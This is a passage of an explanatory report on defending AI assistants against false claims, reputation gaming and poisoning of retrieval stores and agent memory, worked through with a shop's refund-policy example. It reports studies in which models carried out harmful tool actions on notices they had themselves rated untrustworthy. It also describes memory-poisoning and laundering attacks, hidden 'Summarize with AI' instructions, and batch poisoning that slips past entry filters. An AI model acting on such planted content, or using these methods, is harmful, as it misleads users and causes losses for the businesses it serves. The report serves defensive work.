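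Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a public set of questions and passages, with one to five poisoned documents per question. It improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the answers. The data contain no dates or authors, so the test doesn't cover either correction, and it is unclear how the researchers decided the direction of the links.

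Jia and colleagues also tested the system on five questions about hacking groups, using a store of about 300 excerpts with ten poisoned passages for each question. It answered four correctly. On the fifth, its search found only poisoned passages, and it gave no answer because none had a high score. In another test, a fake blog post declared a web address harmless before the attackers had used it. Without credibility scores, the model repeated the claim, but with them it correctly said that it didn't know. The researchers acknowledge that so few cases are only illustrative.

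The simulated attackers did not know about AuthRank, so they did not try to build support for their forgeries. AuthRank also penalizes honest new documents, because no later document has had time to support them. The shop's announcement of its December extension would start with the same link score as a forgery, and only the author correction could raise it. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often the method suppresses genuine new reports.

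### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms if false claims are rare. Suppose customers make 10,000 claims and 2% of them are false. If the scorer catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it will flag 180 false claims and 490 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
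| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. If the shop refused every flagged customer, it would turn away 490 honest customers to stop 180 false claims. Refusal would be worthwhile only if accepting a false claim cost the shop more than 2.7 times as much as rejecting a true one.

The same scorer would be right in about 95% of its flags in a typical laboratory test, where half of the claims are false. A shop therefore needs to estimate what share of its customers' claims are false before it can interpret a published accuracy figure. Because the scorer's flags are so much less reliable in the shop, asking for a receipt or an order number makes more sense than refusing, since an honest customer can usually supply one.

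### Models that act on notices they distrust

The assistant could also rate claims itself. *Beyond Belief* compared how models rated 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 credible news items. On a seven-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini each rated the news more than two points higher on average. The models may have recognised some of the false claims from their training data, which would not help them judge a claim about a small shop's refund policy.

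The main experiment tested whether such ratings affect what a model does. The researchers wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a legitimate one. Seventy-nine of the false notices requested payments or login details, as familiar scams do. The other 117, labelled logistics notices in the paper, gave false schedules, locations or procedures. Five models rated each notice from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required. The model had simulated tools that could submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add a calendar event.

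| Model | Harmful calls, no rating step | Harmful calls, after rating | Harmful calls on notices rated 3 or lower | Harmful calls, after rating and a warning | Legitimate calls, after rating | Legitimate calls, after rating and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
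| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Models that rated a notice untrustworthy (3 or lower) still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request for payment or login details but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it rated those 1.70 on average. A false refund period looks more like a logistics notice than a scam, so an assistant's caution about scams may not protect the shop.

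Removing the rating step increased harmful calls by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for the notices that requested payments or login details. A test that includes this step will therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a product without it. Reminding the models of their earlier ratings just before they acted reduced harmful calls by 16 points on average, but made no difference for Qwen3-14B.

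Some of the behaviour the experiment counted as harmful was obedience to a direct request, often about something the model couldn't check. The scoring also ignored whether the model warned the user as it acted. To separate obedience from trust, the researchers had users forward the details and ask the assistant to handle them as it thought best. Harmful calls fell to 54% of their previous level, and legitimate calls fell by a similar proportion. For notices that the models distrusted, the rate of harmful calls fell from 67% to 27%.

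Making the notices look more suspicious had much less effect. Spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful calls by only 4.8 percentage points. On 204 cases adapted from real fact-checked claims and scam text messages, the four open models also carried out 65–99% of the attacks they had rated 3 or lower.

A short warning that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee requests are often fraudulent helped four of the five models. Longer messages with examples of false notices worked no better. The warning reduced Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful calls from 29% to 7%, but also its legitimate calls from 89% to 48%. If 2% of 10,000 requests were false and these rates held, the warning would prevent 44 harmful actions and block about 4,000 legitimate ones.

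The researchers also retrained two models on 249 false notices, which the models were taught to refuse, and 249 legitimate ones. On real attacks, with the rating step in place, harmful calls fell from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.8% to 15.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama still completed 96.6% of legitimate requests, but Gemma completed only 83.9%, down from 97.5%. Without the rating step, the retrained Llama made harmful calls in 70.9% of cases and the retrained Gemma in 43.8%, and Llama's results varied widely between training runs. Retraining on legitimate requests alone made both models more likely to carry out harmful actions, so teaching an assistant to use the refund software could make it easier to exploit.

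### Putting an enforced rule behind the score

A low score protects the shop only if something outside the model acts on it. The refund software could itself look up the purchase date and the policy, then reject any refund after day 30 unless a clerk has approved it. The assistant might still tell a customer that the period is 90 days, but it could not pay out on that basis.

When no database can settle a claim, the rule has to use the score. The shop might accept an unchecked claim about shoe size, ask for proof before replacing a parcel reported missing, and have a person review any claim that a clerk promised something. It can set the score thresholds for these responses according to what each mistake would cost and how often customers' claims are false.

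Applying the rule also requires identifying which claim an action depends on. If the assistant requests a refund and gives only the order number and the amount, the software cannot determine that the request rests on something the customer said. Each request should therefore include the facts behind it and their sources. The software should take both from its own records, because a model that has accepted the 90-day claim may list it as shop policy.

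## User reputation scores and the permissions they unlock

When no record can settle a customer's claim, such as one about a clerk's promise over the phone, the shop can still consider the customer's track record. A customer whose checkable claims have nearly all been true seems safer to believe than one whose claims have repeatedly been false. The shop can summarize this record in a reputation score and tie permissions to it, such as a refund without proof or the right to suggest a correction to a help article.

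The refund period should not depend on a customer's reputation, because the shop can check its policy page. If the page doesn't say 90 days, a claim of 90 days is wrong even when a loyal customer makes it. Reputation matters for claims the shop cannot check, but the shop has to calculate it from claims it can check. The method therefore assumes that people are about as truthful about a phone call the shop can't verify as about an order date it can. That is reasonable for honest customers, but a fraudster has an incentive to tell the truth where the shop keeps records and lie where it doesn't.

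### The Beta reputation score

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) presents a simple reputation formula that came out of research on online markets. It uses the number of good and bad acts a user has committed so far to estimate how likely the user is to behave well next time. Jøsang and Ismail wanted a firmer statistical basis than that of sites such as eBay, which simply added feedback together.

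The derivation starts from an unknown rate of good conduct, *p*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Before any evidence arrives, every value of *p* is equally likely. After *a* good acts and *b* bad ones, the probability density at each value is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, which gives a beta distribution. The score is the average of *p* under that distribution:

score = ∫ pᵃ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵇ dp ÷ ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp

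Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers *x* and *y*, ∫ pˣ(1 − p)ʸ dp equals x! y! / (x + y + 1)!. Substituting that into both integrals and cancelling leaves:

score = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

The effect is the same as if every user started with one good act and one bad act on record, so a newcomer scores 0.5. At the refund desk, a good act is a claim the shop's records confirm, and a bad act is one they refute. Claims that nobody can check should count as neither, or honest complaints about tight shoes would lower customers' scores.

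A customer with 18 confirmed claims and 2 refuted ones scores 19/22, or 0.86. Suppose the shop gives refunds without proof to anyone who scores at least 0.7, and this customer starts to lie. Even if the shop catches each false claim before the next arrives, the score after five is still 19/27, or 0.704, so the sixth also passes. The score then falls to 19/28, or 0.68, which is below the threshold.

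A customer with a longer record can make more false claims before losing the permission. With 98 confirmed claims and 2 refuted ones, the customer could make 40. Over time, the score approaches the share of checked claims that were true, so with a threshold of 0.7, a customer who spaces out false claims can keep the permission indefinitely while nearly 30% of the checked claims are false.

One of two refinements Jøsang and Ismail offer is a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old totals each time a new act arrives. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good acts adds up to only 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so the score cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. If a customer with that score then made three false claims in a row, the third would take the score below 0.7. But the factor shrinks the total for bad acts just as quickly, and one confirmed claim would then lift the score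 back to 0.71.

The other refinement gives more weight to claims that involve more money. Without it, an attacker could make 18 trivial true claims, such as correctly stating an order number, and reach a score of 0.95, which is high enough for eight false refund claims to pass. If each trivial claim counts for a tenth of a refund claim, the same 18 claims bring the score to only 0.74, and the first refuted refund claim lowers it to 0.58.

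The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer scores 0.5, and so does a customer with ten confirmed claims and ten refuted ones, although the shop knows nothing about the first and has good reason to doubt the second. A rule that uses the score should therefore also use the number of checked claims.

### Combining conduct with credentials

*Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) presents a guardrail based on a user's track record and any credentials they can show. A guardrail is software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The paper's motivating example is a police officer who needs information about crime that a chatbot refuses to give the public.

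The first part of the trust score, direct interaction trust, adapts the Beta formula:

DT = (a + w × c + 1) / (a + n × b + 2)

Here *a* and *b* count the user's recent safe and unsafe messages, and *n* ensures that an unsafe message lowers the score more than a safe one raises it. Each message is weighted by e^(−γ × age), so older messages count less. If γ is 0.1 per day, a message from a week ago counts about half as much as one from today. The term *c* measures how closely the current message resembles the user's earlier ones, and *w* sets how much that resemblance affects the score.

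At the refund desk, this formula would wrongly raise the trust score of a customer who keeps repeating the 90-day claim. The messages are harmless and nearly identical, so they would increase both the safe count and the consistency bonus.

The second part, authority-verified trust, comes from outside bodies that vouch for the user, such as a university that confirms a staff email address. The system averages these bodies' ratings, giving more weight to a body that it ranks highly, that holds more favourable information about the user, or whose rating agrees with the system's own experience. It also multiplies each rating by the relevance of the user's profession to the question. If a single body rates a chemist at 0.9, the score is about 0.86 for a question with a relevance of 0.95 and 0.18 for one with a relevance of 0.2.

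The overall score is a weighted average of the two:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

The weight η depends on who vouches for the user:

- If the body has the top ranking, η is 1 and only the credentials count.
- If the body has a low ranking, or the user's average conduct falls below a set minimum, η is 0 and only conduct counts.
- In other cases η lies in between and rises as the user's conduct improves.

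The overall score determines how many layers of a confidential document store the model may use in its answer. In one demonstration about explosives, the system refused chemists who scored below 0.8, as it would refuse the public. A score of 0.8 unlocked less critical information, and 0.95 unlocked the most dangerous layer. The system rechecks a user's credentials after every ten high-risk interactions, whatever the score.

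Hu and colleagues tested the design on 3,000 harmless prompts and 520 harmful ones, which they sorted by whether the topic matched the user's profession. For a high-trust user, the system allowed 97.53% of in-domain questions and 0.83% of out-of-domain ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, allowed 96.30% and 89.94%, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. GPT-4 allowed 27.16% and 3.07%.

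The researchers invented the user profiles in this test, including the ratings and professions, because they could not get real data from organizations that verify people. The result is evidence that the software follows the credentials it receives, but not that real verifiers would supply accurate ones or that impostors would fail to get them. The test also favored the new system over the other guardrails, because the new system was built to match questions to verified professions.

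More importantly for the shop, the system scores users on whether they have behaved safely and who vouches for them, not on whether they tell the truth. It then decides who may read sensitive material. Verifying identity suits that purpose because the danger depends on who receives the answer, but verifying that a user is a chemist does not make their false claim about the refund period true.

Matching credentials to topics is still worth borrowing. When the researchers removed it for a user with mid-ranked credentials, the share of sensitive prompts that got the most relaxed treatment rose from 61.11% to 78.33%, and none got the strictest. The shop could similarly let a returns clerk edit articles about returns but not articles about product safety.

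### Permissions for the refund desk

The shop could combine reputation and verified roles like this:

| User | Basis for trust | Refund without proof | Write permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | None yet | Up to $20 | Own notes, stored as the customer's statements |
| Established customer | A score of at least 0.7 from ten or more checked claims | Up to $60 | Own notes, plus suggested corrections that staff review |
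| Returns clerk | Verified job | As the job allows | Help articles about returns |
| Policy manager | Verified job | As the job allows | The refund page |

Reputation separates only the first two rows. Customers cannot earn permission to edit the refund page through good conduct, because a mistake there would affect every other customer. The cap on each refund limits how much a customer with a good record can gain by lying, so the six false claims in the earlier example would cost the shop at most $360.

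Staff can still be wrong, and someone else can still take over their accounts. A job title shows that someone is authorized to change a page, not that the change is correct. For a page as important as the refund policy, the shop might also require a second manager to approve the edit.

### Scores for software agents

Software agents write a growing proportion of the text in shared stores, and they can repeat a user's false claim or invent their own. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that several agents share on one person's computer. The system records which agent wrote each item and gives every agent a trust score. By default, it blocks agents with scores below 0.3 from writing or deleting anything.

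Each agent starts with the maximum score of 1.0. Every good or bad signal then changes the score by:

δ / (1 + 0.01 × n)

Here *n* is the number of signals the agent has accumulated. A write that contradicts existing content has a δ of −0.02, flagged content has −0.03, and an abnormal burst of activity has −0.025. Good signals have a δ between +0.01 and +0.02. Bhardwaj says the bad signals are deliberately larger so that trust is harder to gain than to lose.

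An agent that writes nothing but contradictions loses only 0.02 the first time, about 0.0198 the second time, and slightly less each time after that. It makes 42 contradictory writes before its score falls below 0.3 if *n* starts at 0, or 43 if *n* starts at 1.

A good history makes the problem worse, because *n* counts good signals as well as bad ones. After 100 good signals, the next penalty is only half its original size. Assuming the score cannot exceed 1.0, the agent could then make 84 contradictory writes before being blocked. The formula is meant to make established scores more stable, but this also protects an agent that starts behaving badly.

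These calculations assume that the system detects every contradiction. If an agent writes that the refund period is 90 days before anything else in the store mentions refunds, there is no contradiction to detect. A later note with the correct figure of 30 days might then count as the contradictory one.

Bhardwaj's trust experiments use a different rule. Agents start at 0.667, as if they had one more good act than bad under a Beta score, and perform 200 operations each. In a group with one attacker, the honest agents averaged 0.946 and the attacker finished at 0.048. A "sleeper" that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictions finished at 0.249, below the blocking threshold. No honest agent lost its permission. These results are encouraging for simulated agents with clear differences in conduct, but the final scores don't measure how many false notes entered the store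 while the scores were falling. The experiments also don't test the rule that starts every agent at 1.0.

Scores can also determine how much an agent's answer counts, instead of blocking it completely. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, had teams of agents answer questions together. They call their measure a credibility score, though it is a reputation score in the sense used here because it reflects past conduct. Each agent starts at a default such as 0.5, and the system updates its score after every question:

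new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to +1 for a good one, and the learning rate η sets how fast scores change. The contribution is the agent's share of responsibility for the answer. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.5 that contributed half of a completely wrong answer would fall to 0.45. An honest agent that the others overruled should lose much less, because it contributed little.

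When agents answer separately, the researchers can measure each agent's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference an agent makes across all possible subsets of the team. The calculation grows too quickly to be practical for large teams, and it doesn't work when agents influence each other's answers. In those cases, another language model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution. The agents never see these estimates, which makes the estimates harder to game.

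The main experiments used two honest agents and three that deliberately introduced subtle errors, so a simple majority vote could easily go wrong. On school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-7B answered 75.5% correctly with the scores and 65% without them. Llama 3.2-3B improved from 23% to 43% when the system arranged its agents in a chain by score. Mistral-7B lost seven percentage points on research questions, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across all models and tasks.

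All the agents were small models, and GPT-4o mini judged the quality of the team's answers. The system needs this outside judgement to identify the honest agents when most are hostile. Without it, three liars could reward one another and drive down the honest agents' scores. The shop can reliably check claims about order dates and policy, but not about promises made over the phone.

A language model could also estimate trust directly from records of who trusts whom. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight models, including GPT-5, and applied the best combinations of model and prompt to five real datasets. The models did better than existing methods when labelled examples were scarce, but worse than the best specialised systems when they were plentiful. Attackers could mislead the models by tampering with the trust records or the examples in the prompt, though a defence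 improved performance under attack by up to 29.08%. If a shop already has counts of confirmed and refuted claims, a formula that a clerk can check by hand seems a better choice than another model that attackers could deceive.

### Fake accounts and fresh starts

A reputation score belongs to an account, and one person can have many accounts. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the creation of multiple identities as a Sybil attack on reputation systems. Fake accounts can rate each other highly, confirm each other's claims or outvote honest users.

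Users can still manipulate reputation scores that depend on what happens to their contributions. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) studied systems for jointly written content in which authors gain reputation when their text lasts and lose it when others revert it. The paper found existing systems of this kind vulnerable to one person coordinating several accounts. Similarly, a customer could add "90 days" to a help article with one account and defend the edit with others.

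Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating according to the reputation of the person who gives it. In their formula, praise from an account with no record has no effect, so two new accounts cannot raise each other's reputations. But praise from an account with three good acts and no bad ones counts for half a good act, so a few honest purchases would let the two accounts start raising each other's reputations again.

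The shop can avoid this by ignoring customers' ratings of each other and counting only claims that its own records confirm. An attacker could still use fake accounts to make one false claim each. Under the basic Beta score, two confirmed claims raise a newcomer's score to 0.75, enough to pass the 0.7 threshold and get one false claim accepted. With ten accounts, an attacker could make 20 minor true claims and then collect ten false refunds. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would require eight confirmed claims from each account, but many honest customers don't make that many in years. Requiring a paid order for each account would also make the attack more expensive, but it would exclude people who received their shoes as a gift.

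A user with a bad record can also escape it by returning under a new name, which ENISA calls whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse this with a repeated game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1.

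When names are permanent, everyone can do well by cooperating, provided players usually stay long enough for retaliation to matter. A player who cheats gains in one round but faces retaliation in the next. When new names are free, a cheater can discard the old name and return as a trusted newcomer. The other players can remove the advantage of starting again by treating newcomers badly until they have earned trust.

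Friedman and Resnick considered a more generous arrangement, in which players trust all newcomers until somebody cheats and then withdraw that trust from everyone. But a single malicious player or accidental mistake would set off the punishment. They prove that in a large population where such events sometimes happen, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than distrusting newcomers. In their model, even a carefully designed system must treat honest newcomers poorly if players can easily change names.

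Two measures can make it harder for users to escape a bad record by taking a new name. An entry fee makes a fresh start expensive but excludes honest people who have little to gain from joining. The alternative is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which a certificate provider issues only once to each person for a given setting, without revealing the person's real name. This preserves some privacy, but the provider must be able to recognise the same person twice, and an undeserved bad record becomes as hard to escape as a deserved one.

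### Saved-up good conduct and stolen accounts

An attacker may build a good reputation and then use it for one profitable lie. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale collapsed.

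The shop's best protection is to limit what a score can unlock. A perfect record of $20 claims is little evidence of how a customer would behave with $2,000 at stake, so a large refund should still require proof. This means extra work for honest customers with expensive orders, including the shop's most loyal ones.

Making scores react faster to recent bad conduct also helps, but it punishes people for accidents. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru describe a trade-off between resisting users who alternate between good and bad conduct and accepting newcomers or people who have misbehaved before. They note that a temporary connection problem may give even an honest participant in a computer network a low reputation. A batch of incorrect delivery records could do the same to the shop's customers.

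An attacker can also act before the score reflects their earlier false claims. In simulations, Sirur and Muller found that attackers did clearly better when information about their conduct spread with a delay (*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*). In the earlier example, six false claims passed even though the shop refuted each one immediately. If each refutation arrived ten claims late, 16 would pass. Limiting how many unproven refunds a customer can receive before staff have checked the earlier ones would reduce the loss, but it would also delay refunds for a customer whose whole order arrived damaged.

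An attacker who steals an account doesn't have to earn a reputation. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system authenticates its users and that nobody can change identity, so their score doesn't protect against theft. A thief who takes over the account with 18 confirmed claims also gets its 0.86 score and higher refund limit.

The system of Hu and colleagues is especially vulnerable to account theft when a top-ranked body has vouched for the victim, because it then ignores the account's conduct. The check after every ten high-risk interactions limits the damage, but ten answers may be enough for the thief. The shop could instead ask for a new login code before it pays a refund on an unproven claim, and suspend the higher limit after the password or delivery address changes. Those checks inconvenience people who have just moved house or lost their phone. After a theft, staff should also remove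 the thief's claims from the customer's record, which they can do only if the shop stores individual events as well as the current score.

### Newcomers and earned trust

Every defence against disposable accounts also burdens honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies in which a girl had posed as a parent for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information to verify who they were, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

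Reputation scores can also be unfair to existing users. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a trustworthy system must recognise its users as legitimate sources of knowledge. They draw on the philosophical idea of epistemic injustice, in which people's credibility or experience is systematically downgraded. A customer who buys shoes once a year may know exactly what a clerk promised, but under a score based on frequent claims, that customer would have little more credibility than a stranger. Time decay makes this worse because the customer's few confirmed claims lose weight before the next purchase.

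Credentials carry a similar risk. Hu and colleagues suggest basing authority-verified trust on attributes such as job title, social reputation and family background. A customer's family background is poor evidence of what happened to their parcel, and a shop that used such attributes would give more credibility to customers who already had status.

There is still a good case for earned trust. Without it, the shop would have to treat a customer with 50 honest claims like an account opened this morning, asking both for proof or neither. Hu and colleagues also argue that a changing score is fairer than a fixed permission because people can recover from past mistakes, much as someone who once defaulted on a loan can rebuild their credit. Friedman and Resnick's result also supports earned trust, because if newcomers get everything that established users get, a good record loses much of its value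 and users can discard a bad one without losing anything.

How much the newcomer loses matters more than whether the shop treats newcomers differently at all. As with flagged claims, asking for evidence is better than refusing, since most honest customers could photograph a damaged parcel in a minute. The newcomer in the table can still ask questions, receive any refund the records support and have a small claim accepted without proof. The newcomer only has to earn permission to skip the evidence on larger claims.

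Customers also need a way to correct the score, because any error in the shop's checks affects it. If the policy page is out of date, the shop will mark a customer's correct claim about the December extension as refuted. If that is her first checked claim, her score drops to 0.33, and she then needs four confirmed claims to reach 0.7 instead of the usual two. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users should be able to inspect and contest a system's outputs, and it makes sense to apply this to reputation scores too. The shop could show customers which claims counted against them and let a clerk reverse mistakes, though a detailed explanation would also help an attacker learn which claims the shop checks.

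## Controlling what enters memory, shared stores and training feedback

Permissions control who can write to a store, but a permitted writer can still be wrong. A false claim does more damage when it is stored than when it stays in one conversation, because it reappears in later conversations or reaches other customers, often without the original exchange that would show its source.

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When clicked, these buttons tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, not how often an assistant stored the instruction. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* warns that a stored entry can affect later, unrelated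 conversations, including ones about health or finance, without the user realising it. The buttons use prompt injection, but they can leave a false claim about whom to trust in the assistant's memory.

### Four steps before a claim becomes a stored fact

Write control means deciding what a system may save, for whom and for how long. Suppose the customer who was emailed the December announcement tells the assistant that refunds on December purchases run for 90 days. The shop could handle her claim in four steps:

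1. The software labels the claim with its origin: this customer, by chat, on 10 January.
2. It quarantines the claim, so that the assistant can take it into account in her conversation but not in anyone else's.
3. A clerk or another program checks the claim against the policy page and the shop's announcements.
4. If the claim passes, the shop promotes it to the help store. If it fails, or nobody finishes the check by a deadline, it expires.

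A customer who claims 90 days for a July purchase would go through the same steps, and the claim would fail the check.

### Labels that survive rewriting

An origin label protects the shop only if it stays with the claim. Assistants often store summaries instead of a customer's exact words, so "customer says the period is 90 days" can become "refund period: 90 days". In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen. An agent can rewrite an untrusted claim as its own note. A trusted tool can repeat the claim, as when the shop's ticket system returns text a customer typed. An attacker can also plant the claim in several places so that the copies appear to confirm each other.

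Louck's remedy is origin-bound authority. The software assigns each label by the channel through which the information arrived, never by its content. Anything derived from an untrusted item, including an agent's summary or a tool's output, is also labelled untrusted. An untrusted item cannot lead to a consequential action, such as a payment, unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly authorises that exact action. Two systems that draw on the same original source count as one. For the December extension, the sources might be the manager's announcement and the shop's sales records, provided neither was copied from the other.

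Louck tested origin-bound authority on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. With origin-bound authority, no attack succeeded in 192 trials of the direct attack and 192 of each laundering method. The system still allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. A simple content-trust score, which stood in for systems like SuperLocalMemory, stopped all the direct attacks but none of the laundered attacks that had worked without a defence.

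The zero follows from the design, because the software refuses actions based on untrusted items and the benchmark supplied the correct labels. A real shop would also have to work out which stored item an assistant relied on when it requested a refund. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade a system that identifies the item by matching text.

Louck also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item triggered an action without the required confirmation or authorisation. A further machine check and an argument done by hand extend this result towards systems of any size.

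The guarantee assumes that every label is correct when the software writes it, that the confirming sources are independent, and that nobody has taken over the channel for user authorisations. In a test with three models, 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker compromised two independent sources.

Origin-bound authority restricts actions but not answers, so the assistant at the refund desk could still tell a customer that the period is 90 days, even if it could not pay on that basis. The method's default rules also treat whatever the user types as trusted, because the user of a personal agent is normally its owner. A customer could therefore make the 90-day claim trusted just by typing it. To prevent this, the shop would have to label customers as outsiders and reserve the user label for staff. It would then need an exception for the small, capped refunds it gives without proof.

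### Quarantine with a deadline

The safest quarantine hides a new item until it passes a check. But some stores, such as one that follows breaking news, may need to show new items at once. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a compromise in which a new item is visible immediately but disappears if no check has approved it by a deadline. A late approval brings it back. An unchecked item can therefore stay visible for at most:

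deadline + time the system takes to hide the item

This limit holds only if the timer runs separately from the queue of checks. In one simulation with a long backlog, items stayed visible for about 50 times the deadline when expiry had to wait in the same queue.

The main tests used stores of 600 documents and six poisoned passages, with a heavy backlog of checks. On real newsgroup posts, searches returned poisoned passages a median of 49 times with no checks, 34 times with checks but no deadline, and 7 times with a one-second deadline. When the system hid each item until it passed a check, searches never returned a poisoned passage, but clean items took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of a few milliseconds. The deadline also made all six new clean items from honest contributors disappear before their checks finished. Five reappeared, typically about five seconds later.

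Those tests assumed a perfect checker. The researchers then tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages written in the style it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 written in another style. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items. Every poisoned passage the detector approved stayed visible until the end of the test, because a deadline cannot help once a checker has approved a passage.

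A shop has little reason to accept this risk. A correction to a help article can usually wait a day, so the shop can hide suggestions until a clerk has read them. The deadline would then mainly remove suggestions that nobody has reviewed, and the shop should tell the customer when that happens so a valid correction does not disappear unnoticed.

### What screening at entry misses

A filter at entry can also block honest contributions. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) therefore tests filters for agent memory on harmless content too, and reports their false alarms as prominently as the harmful content they catch.

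Filters can also miss an attack because they consider each document separately. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a filter that rejects any document likely to appear in the results for many different questions, since it could influence many answers. An attacker can instead add ten documents that all match a single question. Each passes the filter because it affects only that question, but together they can fill all ten places in the results.

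In a test with 100,000 documents, the attack made Qwen2.5-7B give the planted answer to 88% of the targeted questions, up from 0%. A second filter looked for odd-sounding text, but it flagged none of the documents because they were fluent.

Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier to examine whole batches of documents. With its threshold set to flag 1% of honest uploads, it caught only 4.2% of the attacks. A shop launching a new product might add ten articles about it in one day, and this kind of filter could fail to distinguish them from an attacker's ten articles aimed at one question.

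The 4.2% depends heavily on which honest uploads the researchers compared with the attacks. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from honest batches of documents with their original embeddings, including batches on niche topics. It failed only when the researchers moved the embeddings of honest batches to the kind of location an attack has to occupy. They argue that honest niche uploads would have embeddings there too, but they do not measure how often this happens.

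The paper also proves a limit for any filter that sees only the embeddings of new documents and a set of sample questions:

share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different attacks and honest uploads look to the filter. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. If TV were 0.03, a filter that flagged 1% of honest batches could catch at most 4% of attacks. The inequality is sound, but it rules out a good filter only if TV is small. Pathak and Sharma infer from the classifier's failure that TV is small, but a better classifier might find a difference.

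The abstract claims that the attack defeats every filter at entry, but the proof does not cover comparing new entries with existing documents or checking their provenance. For example, a clerk who reads ten new articles giving the period as 90 days can compare them with the policy page, and can see from their provenance that one customer wrote them all.

Pathak and Sharma also built a detector that runs when the system answers a question. It flags the question if most of the documents retrieved for it are recent and rarely retrieved for other questions. In their test, it caught all the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless cases. But an attacker could wait until the documents were no longer recent, send fake questions to make them look popular, or target a question that many people already ask. Customers probably ask about the refund period often, so the detector might protect that answer least.

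### Letting stored items earn trust

The shop's policy manager can decide which claims to promote, but a memory store shared by thousands of users may have nobody with that authority. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which each stored item earns trust independently of its author's reputation, so someone who takes over a respected account gains only one vote.

PerMIT starts by protecting a single user with two models. One plans and uses tools but sees only placeholders for untrusted memories, while the other can read those memories but has no tools. Before the first model can use an untrusted value, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user or another model accepts or rejects the value.

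Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this arrangement:

- Action integrity means that every value sent to a sensitive tool, such as refund software, is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved exactly for that tool.
- Reasoning integrity means that hidden memories can affect the agent only through what the gate displays. If two runs have the same user input, random choices and timing, and the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden memories differ.

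The researchers checked the single-user core of these proofs in Lean 4, software that verifies each step of a proof. The theorems assume that source labels are correct, that stored items do not change and that the gate displays them faithfully. In the paper, trust means provenance and authorisation, so the theorems do not cover whether an approved value is true. As with Louck's system, the shop would have to treat customers as outsiders, because otherwise a customer could make the "90 days" claim trusted just by typing it.

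Approval also lasts beyond the case it was given for. If a clerk approves the amount $60 for use in the refund software, the agent can use that amount again for another order without asking. To prevent this, the shop would need a separate rule that ties each approval to one order.

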